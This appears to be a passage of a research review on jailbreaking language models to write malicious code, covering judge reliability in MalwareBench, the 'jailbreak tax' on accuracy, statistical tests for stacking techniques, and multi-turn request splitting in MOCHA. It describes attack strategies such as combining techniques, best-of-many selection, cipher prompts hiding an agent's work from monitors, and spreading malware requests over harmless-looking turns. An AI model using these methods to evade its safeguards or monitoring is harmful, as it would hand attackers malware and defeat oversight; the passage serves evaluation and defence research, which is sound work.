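The developers compared their judges with experts on 300 responses, but 29 models answering 3,520 prompts produce about 102,000. A judge can also agree with experts on most responses and still score systematically too high or too low. The judges' means of 1.21 and 1.70 are 0.49 apart, so at least one must differ by about a quarter of a point or more from the average the experts would have given. That is more than twice the 0.10 difference between direct and jailbroken requests with GPT-4o as judge.

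Judges are also much more accurate on some responses than on others. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* compared its own judge with the median rating of five people on 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.077 over all responses, but 0.196 on those that people had rated as at least partly harmful. The overall error was lower because most responses were refusals or useless, and those are easy to recognize. Quality given compliance depends entirely on grading actual answers, which is harder.

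A judge that only reads the code may also miss bugs. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that success rates can mislead even when everyone measures them the same way, because an answer may look cooperative but contain steps that are wrong or do not fit together. MalwareBench's top score therefore means that a judge considered the code complete. Finding out whether the code works requires running it, as some tests of coding agents do.

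### Why models moved in opposite directions

DeepSeek-R1's mean score rose from 1.80 for direct requests to 2.45 averaged over the eleven techniques, while Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 2.98 to 2.04. Both changes are larger than the average gap between the strictest and the most lenient judge, so differences between judges probably can't explain them.

The models' different scores on direct requests explain part of the contrast. No answer can score more than 4, so a mean of 2.98 implies that Llama-3.3-70B answered at least 74.5% of the direct requests. Its compliance could grow by a factor of 1.34 at most, and any larger loss of quality would lower the mean. DeepSeek-R1 started with a lower mean and may have refused more direct requests, which would have left its compliance more room to grow. But a lack of room for improvement can't explain why Llama-3.3-70B's mean fell by almost a third. Its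 answers must have become worse, or it must have refused requests it had previously answered, as several models in RMCBench did when the researchers added a template.

The results vary so much between models that twelve are too few to establish a small average effect. Even if the other ten models had all changed by the same amount, the two models above would give the average change a standard error of about 0.10, which is as large as the fall itself. The actual standard error can only be higher. If the twelve are a sample of the models people might use, MalwareBench's results are compatible with a modest average rise or a modest average fall in harmfulness.

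The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and compliance has more room to grow in a stricter model. If quality fell by as much as GPT-4o measured, a model that answers 10% of direct requests would need to answer only a little over 14% of jailbroken ones for its mean score to rise.

### What a drop in answer quality can mean

Lower scores don't prove that jailbreaks confuse models, because the newly answered requests may be harder. But that can't fully explain the drop if GPT-4o's scores or the average of the three judges' scores are accurate. With GPT-4o as judge, the newly answered requests make up 12.3% of all requests, and each adds at least 1 point. If every request answered before had still been answered equally well, the mean would have risen from 1.45 to at least 1.57. It fell to 1.35, so some answers to the original requests must have got worse or turned into refusals. The most lenient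 judge's mean of 1.70 doesn't rule out harder requests as the whole explanation.

Another possibility is that the models partly refused. A model can stay in character and sound helpful but leave out the dangerous part of a program it could have written in full. The judge would count that as an answer with a low score, so the partial refusal would appear as a loss of quality in the equation from the first section.

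A single scale from 1 to 4 can't distinguish a confused model from a reluctant one. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) proposes sorting responses into five groups instead: refused, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. A confused model should give mainly irrelevant and incorrect answers, while a reluctant one should give more unhelpful ones. The paper argues that elaborate jailbreaks add noise to the response and often make it stray from the original request, so simpler scoring overestimates their success.

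### The best of eleven techniques

An attacker can try all eleven techniques and keep the best result. In MalwareBench, the technique with the highest mean score for each of the twelve models averaged 2.53, 74% higher than the 1.45 for direct requests. Since no answer can score above 4, the models must have answered at least 63% of requests that used the technique that worked best on each model, compared with 39% of direct requests.

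Luck explains some of the increase of 1.08, but only a small part. The highest of eleven measurements tends to be one that chance has pushed upward. Each measurement covers 320 requests, and scores between 0 and 4 can't have a standard deviation above 2, so the standard error of each mean is at most $2/\sqrt{320} \approx 0.11$. If all eleven techniques were equally good, the highest mean would be about 1.6 standard errors too high on average, or at most about 0.18 points. The unnamed judge is a problem for this comparison too, but the increase is more than twice the gap between the most lenient and strictest judges.

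The figure of 2.53 still assumes that the attacker uses the same technique for every request to a given model. Choosing the highest-scoring result for each request would give the same score or a higher one. The attacker could also include the direct request among the options, and so avoid the fall from 2.98 to 2.04 that the average shows for Llama-3.3-70B.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* shows how much scores can rise when the best jailbreak is chosen separately for each question, although its 313 questions have no malware category. The researchers tried 37 jailbreaks on three models released in 2024 or earlier and scored the answers from 0 to 1. No single jailbreak averaged more than 0.74 on any model. Most scored far lower, and only six averaged more than 0.3 on GPT-4o. But when the researchers kept the highest score for each question, the averages were between 0.95 and 0.99.

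Those last figures are probably too high, because taking the highest of 37 scores favors responses that the judge overrated. The judge gave responses that people considered completely harmless an average score of 0.039. In the worst case, that average could come from about one harmless response in 26 getting a perfect score. If such mistakes were independent, 77% of sets of 37 harmless responses would contain at least one. The errors were probably smaller than that on the whole, but the scoring instructions, in the version that Nguyen and colleagues reproduce, encourage overrating by requiring the judge to choose the higher rating when it is unsure.

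There is also no comparison with 37 attempts at a single jailbreak. Models often answer the same prompt differently each time, so some of the improvement would come from repeated attempts rather than different techniques. An attacker also has to recognize the best answer, which is relatively easy with code, at least for programs with a visible effect, because the attacker can run them.

### Measuring ability without refusals

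*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* used the same 37 jailbreaks in both of its tests of ability. One test gave all 313 forbidden questions to Dolphin, a version of Mixtral without refusal training. The other gave GPT-4o a set of 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

The evidence that jailbreaks reduce ability is stronger than the evidence that the jailbreaks which overcame the most refusals also tended to reduce it the most. The researchers measured willingness by keyword matching, which overrated jailbreaks by 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they compared it with human ratings. If a model can't decode a prompt and replies with nonsense, this method counts the reply as a refusal overcome, and the reply also scores low for ability, which alone would create some of the correlation.

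Nikolić and colleagues, whose questions had known answers, tested eight types of jailbreak on three sizes of Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and defined the "jailbreak tax" as

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}},$$

where BaseUtil is the accuracy of the model before the researchers taught it to refuse, and JailUtil is its accuracy on the jailbroken questions that it answered. This is the same as $1 - q_1/q_0$. By that formula, the loss in MalwareBench is 29% with GPT-4o as judge and 18% on the average of the three judges. Those figures are not a true jailbreak tax, because $q_0$ comes from requests that the models chose to answer, whereas Nikolić and colleagues could measure accuracy on all the questions.

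The researchers used three methods to make models refuse. They instructed some models not to answer questions about mathematics or biology, and trained others further on examples of refusals. For Claude, they rewrote harmless arithmetic problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered the model's existing safety training. They also wrote a version about things like unicorns and magic potions, to check that strange subject matter wasn't the cause of any errors.

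The loss of accuracy varied greatly between jailbreaks. On school mathematics, having another language model rewrite the request reduced the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama by up to 91%. Filling the prompt with many examples of a model answering forbidden questions reduced accuracy very little, but in one biology test it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Retraining the model to answer again also preserved most of its accuracy. Since some methods barely reduced accuracy, refusal training itself can't have destroyed the ability to answer correctly. There was no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy, which contradicts the correlation in the earlier paper.

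The two papers' results on rewriting also differ. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, the most effective jailbreaks used one language model to rewrite requests for another. In Nikolić and colleagues' mathematics tests, one of those methods caused one of the largest drops in accuracy. The difference probably comes from the scoring. The StrongREJECT judge rated answers by how specific and convincing they were, and an answer can be both even if the rewriting has changed the question slightly. In mathematics, changing one number in the question makes the answer wrong. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question, but accuracy still fell sharply. Requests for code probably fall between these cases, since some details are essential and others are up to the programmer.

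A large tax need not protect anyone if the model would otherwise refuse. Claude refused 92.8% of the arithmetic problems about harmful subjects. Some jailbreaks got it to answer more than 99% of them, and the largest loss of accuracy was 26%. Taking that largest loss, and assuming that Claude was as accurate as usual on the few problems it had answered before, the number of correct answers still rises by a factor of about

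$$\frac{0.99}{0.072} \times 0.74 \approx 10 .$$

In MalwareBench, the models already answered 39% of direct requests, so jailbreaks had much less room to raise that share. Quality fell by a similar percentage in both cases (26% and 29%), but the effect on the total was very different.

### Stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found that the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found the opposite for Claude models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice questions on biology and other sciences. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of phrasing the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

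| Question set | Claude Haiku 4.5: accuracy without and with jailbreaks | Loss | Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort: accuracy without and with jailbreaks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP Bio (hazardous biology knowledge) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
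| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step cloning problems) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |

The two papers' findings may differ because they tested different jailbreaks. Nineteen of the 28 that Zhu and colleagues used involve ciphers, which better models are better at reading. In transcripts from three Claude models, successful decoding was closely associated with correct answers. Rewriting, by contrast, may remove information from the question before the model sees it, and a better model can't recover that information.

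Almost two thirds of Opus 4.6's average loss of 7.7% comes from one set of questions, CloningScenarios, where it loses only slightly less than Haiku does. Writing a program is more like solving those problems than recalling a fact, because the model has to keep many dependent steps consistent. But the cloning questions are very long, and the typical jailbreak added almost 16,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) to each of them. A request for malware can be a single sentence, which would leave the model much less to decode.

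Zhu and colleagues found much larger losses in a preliminary experiment with an agent. They gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training a set of open-ended biology tasks that required tools, and applied nine jailbreaks. The average score fell by 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the multiple-choice questions. Losses from individual jailbreaks ranged from almost nothing to 76%. For the cipher jailbreaks, the researchers told the agent to do all its work in cipher so that someone monitoring it could not read it, and the agent only partly managed this. Andriushchenko and colleagues found little loss with a simple template, which does not require the agent to keep working in cipher. The 40% loss may therefore reflect the difficulty of working in cipher more than the effect of jailbreaks on agents in general.

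For estimating harm, the accuracy that remains matters more than the percentage lost. Opus 4.6 lost a quarter of its accuracy on the cloning problems, but its jailbroken score of 73.2% was still higher than the 66.7% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored without a jailbreak. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 also outscored Sonnet 4.5 on the other four sets. One automatically optimized attack got past Anthropic's filters on at least 92% of a small set of harmful biology prompts and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. They measured accuracy only for Claude models and only on harmless questions, none of which asked for code, so the size of the loss for malicious programs remains unknown.

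Longer jailbreaks generally reduce accuracy more. Across the 28 jailbreaks, the rank correlation between the number of tokens added and the loss of accuracy was 0.69, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. The relationship held for jailbreaks with and without ciphers. Adding techniques usually makes a prompt longer, so the result suggests that combining more of them could reduce quality further. But length also depends on the type of cipher and the amount of instruction, and the researchers did not vary the number of techniques while keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

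## Several jailbreak techniques in one prompt

Prompts that combine several jailbreak techniques have reached very high success rates, but very few of the experiments can show that the techniques reinforce each other. A combined prompt may succeed because one technique is strong on its own, or because the researchers tried thousands of combinations and reported the best. To rule out the first explanation, researchers need to test the same requests under four conditions: neither technique, technique A alone, technique B alone, and both.

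### What reinforcement would look like

The gains from two jailbreak techniques can't generally be added to predict their combined effect. Suppose a model complies with 40% of direct requests, and with 60% when a tester adds either technique alone. Adding the two 20-point gains predicts 80% compliance when both are used. But if compliance started at 60% and each technique alone raised it to 85%, the same method would predict 110%.

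Working with odds avoids this problem. If compliance is $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, which can grow without limit while $p$ stays below 1. Two techniques have independent effects on this scale if each multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not the other is present. In the example, the odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 for the direct request and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 with either technique, so each technique multiplies them by 2.25. Applying both factors gives

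$$0.667 \times 2.25 \times 2.25 \approx 3.375, \qquad p = \frac{3.375}{1+3.375} \approx 0.77 .$$

Compliance above 77% with both techniques would mean that they reinforce each other, and compliance below 77% would mean that they interfere. The interaction $I$ is the gap between the observed and the predicted logarithm of the odds (the log-odds):

$$I = \ln o_{AB} - \ln o_A - \ln o_B + \ln o_0 ,$$

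where $o_0$, $o_A$, $o_B$ and $o_{AB}$ are the odds in the four conditions.

Two techniques can produce more compliance together than either does alone and still interfere with each other. In this example, 70% compliance would be a real gain for an attacker, who only needs the best available prompt, but the techniques would be partly duplicating or obstructing each other. The choice of scale also matters when effects are small. A result of 78% is slightly higher than independence predicts on the log-odds scale, but slightly lower than the prediction from adding the two gains in percentage points.

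Ceiling effects make the test useless for techniques that already work very well. If each technique alone raised compliance from 40% to 90%, and the two were independent, compliance with both would be 99.2%, but 100 requests aren't enough to distinguish 99% from 97% or 100%. An imperfect judge lowers the ceiling further. If the judge misses one harmful answer in twenty, no prompt can score above 95%, and two strong techniques will seem to interfere even if they don't. The test has a similar problem when a model refuses nearly all direct requests, because $\ln o_0$ then depends on one or two answers.

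Even in the middle of the scale, an interaction is hard to measure, because chance affects all four rates. If the model complied with $c_k$ requests in condition $k$ and did not comply with $r_k$, the standard error of the interaction is approximately

$$SE(I) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left(\frac{1}{c_k}+\frac{1}{r_k}\right)} .$$

With 100 requests per condition, the standard error in the example above is 0.43, so any compliance rate between about 59% and 89% with both techniques would be within two standard errors of independence.

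### The argument for stacking

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) give the best-known argument that combining jailbreak techniques should work. They propose that safety training fails in two ways. One is competing objectives, where a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly conflict with its training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalization, where the request is in a form that the model learned to read from its general training text but that its much narrower safety training never covered. If these weaknesses are separate, a technique that exploits one should add to the effect of a technique that exploits the other.

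Wei and colleagues tested the idea on 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They labelled the answers by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. Techniques 1 and 2 below exploit competing objectives, and technique 3 is an encoding.

| | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 3% | 0% |
| Technique 1 alone | 22% | 0% |
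| Technique 2 alone | 25% | 16% |
| Technique 3 alone | 34% | 38% |
| All three | 56% | 66% |
| All three and a fourth | 69% | 84% |
| The same four and two more | 94% | 81% |

On both models, the three techniques together did much better than any of them alone. On Claude, the combined gain exceeded the sum of the separate gains (54 points), but on GPT-4 it fell well short of the corresponding sum, which would have raised the success rate to 75%. Adding the effects in log-odds predicts an even higher rate for GPT-4, about 98%, so on that scale the techniques look like they interfered with each other, even though this result is the best-known evidence for stacking.

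That prediction is fragile because GPT-4 complied with only one direct request out of 32. The formula for three techniques uses the direct-request odds twice, so three compliant answers instead of one would have lowered the prediction from 98% to 82%. The shortfall is only about 1.7 standard errors. Claude answered no direct requests, so its direct-request log-odds are undefined. Stacking worked on both models, but these results don't establish how the techniques interacted.

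Going from four techniques to six raised success on GPT-4 by 25 points but didn't help on Claude. Results were similar on a second set of 317 requests, where success rose from 86% to 93% on GPT-4 and went from 89% to 87% on Claude.

Wei and colleagues also ran something close to a four-condition test, although they present it as a check on a single technique. They split an encoding technique into two components and tried each separately. GPT-4 complied with 3% of direct requests, 9% and 6% with one component, and 34% with both. About 18% would be expected if the components acted independently, but with so few successes, the difference could easily be chance. Claude complied with none of the 32 direct requests, none with one component, one with the other, and twelve with both. Chance is unlikely to explain a jump from one to twelve, so two changes to a prompt can achieve together what neither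 achieves alone. But the researchers designed the two components to work as one technique, so the result is a poor guide to how techniques that different people invented for different purposes would combine.

The full combinations failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't follow such complicated prompts even when the request was harmless. Wei and colleagues expected the problem to grow as models learned to read more kinds of input, unless safety training kept pace. That may well have been true of the models released soon afterwards, but none of the later studies of stacking repeats these exact combinations. They test others, most of which researchers found by searching.

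### Searching and stacking

An automated search tries many combinations, keeps those that work and builds on them. The best combination's success is due to this repeated selection as well as to the techniques in it.

*h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) used such a search to produce 2,656 successful attacks on six models, and the best attacks succeeded on more than 90% of general harmful requests. How well the attacks worked depended on how long the search ran. It took more than 60 rounds on two of the models for the twenty best attacks to average over 80% success, and fewer than ten on two others. The search scored each candidate on only five requests. A candidate that works half the time will succeed on all five about once in 32 tries, so a long search also collects some that were just lucky.

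*h4rm3l* also shows that the number of techniques in a prompt can depend on how the attack is described. Its most general building block can hold any transformation of text, so a programmer could write the same attack as one step or as five. In the notation of the first section, $\tau_2(\tau_1(P))$ is itself a function of $P$. A test of stacking therefore has to define A and B in advance and use each of them alone, since otherwise anyone can call a long template a combination. Wei and colleagues, for example, describe a popular role-play template as a combination attack. It succeeded on 75% of their requests with GPT-4, more than their own combination of four techniques, and on none with Claude.

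Repeated attempts raise success rates even without combining techniques. *Casting a SPELL* (Huang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates for malicious code of 83.75% on GPT-4.1 Nano, 68.12% on Qwen2.5-Coder and 19.38% on Claude 3.5, with up to 500 tries per request. Choosing the parts of each prompt at random already gave 53.13%, 60.63% and 16.88%, respectively. To isolate the effect of combining techniques, a study would have to give single techniques as many tries as combined ones.

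*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is the largest recent comparison of search methods. It covers current models, but tests them on requests about weapons and cyberattacks in general rather than code. Timm, Struppek and colleagues built prompts from a pool of 67 techniques, first drawing 1,000 combinations at random and then having experts put together another 500. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five subject areas.

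| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Most random combinations were not universal even on the two vulnerable models, so putting several techniques in one prompt is not enough to make a jailbreak universal. The experts chose from the same pool of techniques and did far better, mainly by focusing on a small set that each raised success on average. Some techniques that appeared only in the random combinations made no difference or lowered success. The experts also did best on the same models and subjects where the random combinations worked, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expert guidance made attacks on existing weak points more effective but did not uncover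 different ones.

The average gain from each technique doesn't show how techniques interact. A technique might make a prompt more effective when combined with some techniques and less effective when combined with others. In principle, random combinations are good data for studying this, because an analyst could compare prompts that contained neither, one or both of any two techniques while the others varied at random. With 67 techniques, though, many pairs would appear together in only a few of the 1,000 prompts.

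The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that randomly combining known techniques rarely works on them, but some combinations could still work. The pool allows more than 100 million combinations, and if 0.3% of them were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. The study also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's replies. It tested whole products, which may include filters that check prompts and answers separately from the model, so those filters may explain the zeros as much as refusal training does.

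### Why a second technique can make things worse

Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, came closest to testing interactions systematically. They had a language model rewrite 520 general harmful requests with each of twelve techniques, and then with each of the 132 ordered pairs of different techniques. The targets were DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. A pair counted as successful if both techniques remained recognizable in the final prompt and the pair had a higher success rate than either technique alone. Only 5% to 14% of the pairs met both conditions, depending on the model, and no pair met them on all three models.

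This is a low bar for techniques that each help. If A and B both raise compliance above the direct-request rate, independence on the log-odds scale predicts that the pair will beat the better of the two. If a pair doesn't, the techniques are interfering with each other or the result is due to chance. But Bugnot and colleagues don't report a success rate for direct requests, so we can't check which techniques helped. Several had success rates at or near 0% and may have done worse than asking directly.

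Because the success rate for direct requests is missing, readers also can't calculate the size of an interaction. If two techniques each succeed 10% of the time and direct requests succeed 1% of the time, independent effects would give the pair a 55% success rate. If direct requests succeed 5% of the time, the expected rate for the pair is only 19%. A pair that succeeded 20% of the time would show severe interference in the first case and almost none in the second.

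One technique succeeded on 47% to 70% of requests, while the other eleven averaged 7.3% on DeepSeek, 9.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3.4% on GPT-4 Turbo. Adding a weaker technique to the strongest one generally reduced its success rate. One table in the paper marks a pair containing the strongest technique as a gain on all three models. According to the text, however, such pairs did better than the weaker technique alone but not the stronger one, so comparing them only with the weaker technique would wrongly suggest that combining the two had helped.

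Some of the apparent failures did not actually combine two techniques, because the final prompt lacked recognizable signs of both. Often, a first technique that scrambled the text left no trace of the second. Bugnot and colleagues say that roughly half of the pairs failed to preserve both, but they set the cutoff at the median, which excludes about half of the pairs regardless of the data. For DeepSeek, the median was 134 of 520 prompts, so in half of the pairs both techniques survived in no more than about a quarter of the prompts. If the excluded pairs count as failures, as the paper's formula implies, the share of the remaining pairs that passed is roughly twice the overall share, at 10% to 28%.

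Even that share is hard to interpret. The researchers calculated each pair's success rate only from prompts in which both techniques survived, but used all 520 requests for the single techniques. If the surviving prompts came from easier requests, the pair would look better than it was. The criterion also has no margin for chance, so a pair exactly as good as the better of its two techniques would pass about half the time. Some of the successful pairs probably passed by chance, which would help explain why none passed on all three models.

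Stacked jailbreak techniques might interfere with one another, partly because each one gives the model more to understand, and a model that misreads any of them may miss the request. GPT-3.5 Turbo's trouble with the 2023 combinations is an example. Better models should have less trouble, but longer jailbreaks still tended to reduce accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' tests, so stacking techniques could make a model comply more often but write worse code.

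A layer can also reveal that the prompt is a jailbreak. If each of three layers had an independent 20% chance of triggering a refusal, the model would refuse 49% of the stacked prompts. A recognizable template could cancel out the benefit of a disguise that would have worked alone. Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless request inside the role-play templates. Single techniques also seem to achieve little on many larger models now. In tests by Maple and colleagues, attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers by about 21 percentage points on the three smaller models, but by 7.6 points across all eight. If every model counts equally, the average change for the five larger ones was about zero.

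*Guarding the Guardrails* analyzed conversations in which people tried to jailbreak a model, and most used more than one technique. Two techniques succeeded in 12 of 41 cases (29%) and 12 of 36 (33%) when used alone. The most effective composite strategy succeeded 31.8% of the time, excluding one unusually easy task. But people may add techniques because a request is difficult or a simpler attempt has failed, which would make combinations look weaker than they are. Skilled attackers might also use more techniques, which would make combinations look stronger than they are.

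### The missing experiment on malicious code

None of these studies ran all four conditions on requests for malicious code. Bugnot and colleagues tested single techniques and pairs but give no direct-request rate, and most of their AdvBench requests don't ask for code. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that combining techniques raised success from 14.3% to 71.4%, or from one to five of seven categories of harm. It gives results for only one of its three techniques alone and none for direct requests. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) applied 912 composite strategies to 125 harmful requests, but their main measure scores the prompt's wording rather than the model's answer, so it can't show whether techniques reinforce each other.

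MalwareBench already has three of the four conditions for some models, since its developers tested direct requests and each technique separately. They could add the fourth by applying two techniques at once to the same 320 requests. Eleven techniques make 55 pairs, or 110 if the order matters. Testing all of them would produce false alarms, because about three of 55 pairs would differ from independence by more than two standard errors even if no techniques interacted. Choosing a few pairs in advance would be better, as would confirming any apparent interaction on new requests.

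A study would also need more requests. If the expected rate under independence is 77% and the true rate with both techniques is 85%, it would need roughly 600 requests per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same requests in all four conditions should reduce that number somewhat.

The analysis should keep track of individual requests instead of only comparing averages. A suitable model is

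$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \alpha_i + \beta_A A + \beta_B B + \gamma AB ,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are 1 if the prompt contains that technique and 0 otherwise, $\alpha_i$ reflects how readily the model answers request $i$, and $\gamma$ is the interaction. Averages can create an interaction where none exists. Suppose a model complies with half of the requests 90% of the time and with the other half 10% of the time, and each technique triples the odds for every request. Average compliance is 50% with neither technique, 61% with one and 74% with both. The averages alone would predict 70% for both, so the techniques would appear to reinforce each other although their effects are independent.

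As with single templates, sending harmless programming requests through the same four conditions would help show whether the stack of techniques confuses the model or the model is reacting to the jailbreak itself. A fifth condition, with one technique padded with irrelevant text to the length of the stack, would show how much of the effect comes from length alone.

The judge should see only the original request and the resulting code, so that the style of the prompt can't affect the score. Researchers should run the programs in an isolated environment to check whether they work, report refusals separately from code quality, and give each condition the same number of attempts. Someone who can send two prompts could try technique A and then technique B instead of combining them, so researchers should also compare two attempts with the combined prompt to one attempt with each technique.

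A test of Wei and colleagues' explanation would need to compare pairs of techniques that exploit the same failure of safety training with pairs that exploit different failures. If the explanation is right, techniques that exploit different failures should interfere with each other less, and this difference should appear on several models. The test should use models that comply with a moderate share of direct requests, so that compliance has room to rise or fall.

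## Requests spread over several turns of a conversation

Someone who wants malicious code can spread the request over several turns, either by asking for the program in parts that each look harmless or by starting with general questions and becoming more specific as the model cooperates. In tests, models often refuse less in such conversations than when the request comes in a single prompt. But a conversation also gives the user several tries and can hide what the program is for, so a lower refusal rate doesn't show that the turns themselves weakened the model's safeguards.

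### MOCHA

MOCHA is the only multi-turn collection in Young and Moody's review. To build it, Wahed, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with 387 seed requests and produced three sets of prompts.

| Form of the request | Prompts | Average per seed |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 1,821 | 4.7 |
| Single-turn with a jailbreak added | 5,430 | 14.0 |
| Multi-turn, in up to five parts | 3,601 | 9.3 |

Wahed and colleagues tested 20 models and reported their rejection rates, also called refusal rates. They found weaknesses in both open-weight and closed models and concluded that the multi-turn prompts exposed these weaknesses most.

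The form of the request could change the rejection rate a lot, by 54.1 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Chance can't explain a gap that large. Prompts from the same seed resemble each other, so thousands of them carry less information than thousands of unrelated requests would, but even 100 unrelated requests in each form would give the difference a standard error of at most 7.1 points.

It is harder to say whether a jailbreak or a conversation helps an attacker more, because MOCHA has about three jailbroken prompts for every single-turn prompt. If a model refused 60% of the jailbroken prompts and 40% of the conversations, the conversations would work better on average, but an attacker with three jailbroken versions of a request needs only one of them to work. If the refusals were independent, the model would refuse all three versions only 22% of the time, so the attacker would succeed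 more often with the jailbreaks than with a conversation. In practice, a model that refuses one version is probably more likely to refuse the others, so the true figure would lie somewhere between 22% and 60%.

Single-turn and multi-turn prompts also differ in what they reveal. A single-turn prompt has to describe the whole program, while a request for one part can leave out everything that makes the whole malicious. In RMCBench, models refused far fewer of the requests that lacked openly malicious keywords, even though each was a single message. Some of the difference between MOCHA's single-turn and multi-turn prompts probably has the same cause and would remain if a user pasted all the parts into one message.

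MOCHA's parts are written in advance, so every model receives the same messages and none faces an attacker who searched longer for a weakness. But if a model refuses the second part or asks what the program is for, the script still moves on to the third part, while a person would reword the request or make up an answer. MOCHA's refusal rates may therefore be higher than those a patient user would encounter.

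Wahed and colleagues also fine-tuned models, training them further on MOCHA's data. The models then refused more malicious requests and kept their coding ability. On malicious prompts from other sources, which were not part of the training, rejection rates rose by up to 32.4%, though this is the best case and the typical gain must be smaller. Results on these outside prompts are more informative than an improvement on MOCHA itself, because a model could learn to recognize the style of MOCHA's prompts without getting better at recognizing malicious requests in general.

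Training on conversations with harmless-looking parts could teach a model to refuse those parts. Ransomware shares many parts with backup software, so the model may then refuse people who are writing backup programs. A coding test made up of short, separate tasks could miss this. A better test would use harmless conversations with similar parts in a similar order, so that the model has to work out what the finished program would do.

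### What counts as refusing a conversation

In a five-turn conversation, a model can refuse some messages and answer others. Researchers therefore need a rule for combining the five replies into one result, which they don't need when they test a single prompt.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn jailbreaks, provide notation that helps here. At turn $t$ the user sends a message $q_t$, and the model $\mathcal{M}$ replies with

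$$r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

where $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far. A judge can look at the reply $r_t$ alone or at the whole history $H_t$, and in the simplest case it looks only at the last reply. For refusals, this leads to at least three rules. A study can count a conversation as refused if the model refuses at any turn, if it refuses at the last turn, or if a judge who reads everything decides that the model withheld what the user was after.

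The first two rules can give opposite answers about the same model. Suppose a model refuses each of five messages with an independent probability of 10%. The chance that it refuses at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41 ,$$

so its refusal rate is 41% if any refusal counts and 10% if only the last turn does. If the same model refuses 30% of single-turn requests, then spreading a request over five turns has either raised refusal by 11 points or lowered it by 20. The any-turn rate also depends on the length of the conversation. With two parts instead of five, it would be 19%, although the model is just as willing to answer each message.

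Neither rule measures what the user ends up with, as three possible conversations show.

| What the model does | Any-turn rule | Last-turn rule | What the user has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the second part and writes the rest | Refused | Answered | A program with a gap, which may be easy to fill |
| Writes four parts and refuses the last | Refused | Refused | Most of a program |
| Writes all five parts, but they don't fit together | Answered | Answered | Nothing that runs |

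The any-turn rule makes models look safest, because one refusal makes the whole conversation count as refused even if the model gave useful answers to the other four requests. The last-turn rule works well when the earlier messages only prepare for a single harmful request at the end. It works much less well when the conversation asks for a program in five parts, since the last part may be no more important than the second.

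A judge that reads the whole conversation can in principle handle both cases, but its task is harder because it has to keep track of which code the model wrote and which the user supplied. It might attribute the user's code to the model. A judge that sees only the last reply could make the opposite mistake and label a piece of code harmless when it completes a malicious program. Studies of conversations should therefore report the refusal rate at each turn as well as the overall result, so that readers can score the conversations by a different rule.

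### Whether the parts make a working program

A low refusal rate for harmless-looking parts is worrying only if the parts combine into something harmful. MOCHA's rejection rates can't show whether they do, because they measure how often the model declined, not whether the code works.

One reason the parts may not add up to a harmful program is that whoever split the request left out its harmful element. A model that answers these messages has done nothing wrong, and a refusal would be a mistake. Researchers could check for this by showing only the parts to programmers and asking what the finished program would do. If the programmers can't tell it apart from ordinary software, the prompts don't test whether the model can recognize malicious intent.

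The other reason is that the model may write pieces that don't work together. If each of five parts is correct 90% of the time and errors are independent, all five are correct only 59% of the time. Each piece also has to use the same names, data formats and assumptions as the others, so the model has more chances to make a mistake than it would in one self-contained program.

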